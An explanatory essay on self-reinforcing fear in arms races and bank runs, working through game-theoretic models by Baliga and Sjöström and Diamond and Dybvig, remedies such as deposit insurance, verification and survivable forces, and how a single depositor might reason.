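Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found a similar result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every type of country would prefer that neither country armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few types would arm regardless. Under certain conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium, even if these types are very rare.

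Baliga and Sjöström proved that talk between rivals can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if hostile types are rare enough, even though a country that plans to arm also wants its rival to think it peaceful. The most aggressive types still send the friendly message, hoping to catch the other side unprepared. But moderately aggressive types have reason to send a tougher message, which separates them from the peaceful majority.

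In the surprise attack example, the governments with thresholds below 0.2 make up 16 percent of the total, and they spread fear from the hostile few to everyone else. If they identified themselves, the hostile governments would make up 10 of the remaining 84 percentage points, so a government that received a friendly message would face a danger of about 12 percent. The nervous governments still in that group all have thresholds above 0.2, so none of them would attack.

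Talk by outsiders can also provoke conflict. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who wants one side to be aggressive and knows how aggressive that side is inclined to be. When each side's aggression encourages the other's, the extremist can send a public message that makes both more aggressive. A terrorist attack or an inflammatory speech may work like this, because each side knows that the other has seen it.

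### Remedies that weaken the dependence

In the surprise attack example, the 0.8 measures how strongly fear of attack leads to attack. Reducing it can do more good than reducing the number of hostile governments.

| Change | Share attacking if the feared chance is q | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 + 0.8q | 50% |
| Half as many hostile governments; the others become peaceful | 0.05 + 0.8q | 25% |
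| Half as many governments respond to fear | 0.1 + 0.4q | 17% |
| Inspectors give timely warning of nine attacks in ten | 0.1 + 0.08q | 11% |

Forces that can survive a first strike help because a government that waits has less to lose. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the other side struck while it waited, 70 if both struck at once, and 30 if it struck a side that would have held back. If q is the probability that the other side strikes, striking looks better when q × (100 − 70) is more than (1 − q) × 30, or when q is above 0.5. If the government moves its missiles to submarines, so that it would lose only 75 if struck while waiting, striking looks better only when q is above 0.86. Schelling pointed out that the type of weapon matters too, because missiles that can destroy the other side's missiles give that side a reason to strike first, while missiles that can only retaliate against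 cities don't.

Verification helps because, if inspectors can spot preparations for an attack early enough for a government to protect itself, the government can wait for their report instead of guessing. The last row of the table assumes that one attack in ten would still come without warning, and that nervous governments now fear only those attacks. The weakness of this remedy is false alarms, since a government that attacks whenever an alarm sounds may start the war that the inspections were meant to prevent. Dispersing forces is a safer response to an alarm than launching them.

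Suspending withdrawals does something similar for a bank. If Diamond's bank stops paying after 25 withdrawals, each person who waits gets $1.81 however many others try to withdraw. People who can wait then have no reason to run, so the bank never has to suspend withdrawals. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need their money early. If 30 do, five of them can't withdraw when they need to. Dybvig now considers suspension a poor way to prevent runs, partly because depositors may rush to withdraw before it begins (*Multiple Equilibria*, 2023).

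He thinks deposit insurance is probably the most effective remedy. An insured depositor gets her money back whether or not others run, so their plans no longer matter to her. If people believe the promise, runs don't start and the government rarely has to pay. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a government is better placed than a private company to make this promise because it can raise taxes after a run, while a private insurer would need enough reserves to cover one. Loans from a central bank can also keep a bank open, but depositors may doubt that the central bank will lend.

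Merton reports that an average of 635 US banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance, the average was 28 a year. Deposit insurance may not explain the whole drop, because Congress passed other banking laws at the same time and many of the weakest banks had already closed.

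Capped insurance leaves large depositors with a reason to run, as they did in 2023. Dybvig would prefer full coverage, especially if governments are going to rescue most uninsured depositors anyway. But insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with their money, so its managers can take more risk. Diamond and Dybvig therefore expected that insurance would have to come with regulation. Similarly, survivable weapons may make a government feel safe from a first strike and so more willing to provoke its rival.

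### What one agent can do

A single depositor can't introduce insurance, and her own dollar hardly affects whether the bank survives. She should therefore act on her best estimate of what the others will do, even if everyone would be better off waiting. Suppose she thinks that either only the 25 will withdraw or everyone will. If she withdraws and there is no run, she gives up 53 cents. If she waits and there is a run, she gives up a place in the queue worth $1 on average. So if she cares only about average dollars, she should withdraw when she thinks the chance of a run is above about 35 percent.

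This advice follows from CDT, which takes the other depositors' choices as given. An EDT or FDT agent might reason differently if she thought the other patient depositors were reasoning in the same way as her. If they will all do whatever she does, waiting brings her $1.81 and withdrawing brings her $1 on average, so she should wait. But she needs good grounds for believing that they will. The depositors at Silicon Valley Bank were unusually alike, but anyone who trusted the rest to wait on March 9 would have been wrong.

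A depositor can often do better by acting before there is any sign of trouble. A company with $1 million could keep $250,000 in each of four banks and then ignore rumors about them. This protects the company without endangering anyone else, and it leaves one fewer depositor with a reason to run. A government can get the same benefits by hiding or hardening its missiles, provided the missiles don't also improve its ability to strike first.

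Caution makes everyone worse off when each person's precaution increases the danger to others, who respond by taking the same precaution. Withdrawing money from a bank and preparing to strike first can both have this effect. In a bank run, each depositor acts sensibly given what the others are doing, but together they turn loans that would have paid the patient depositors $136 into $68 of cash for those queuing to withdraw.
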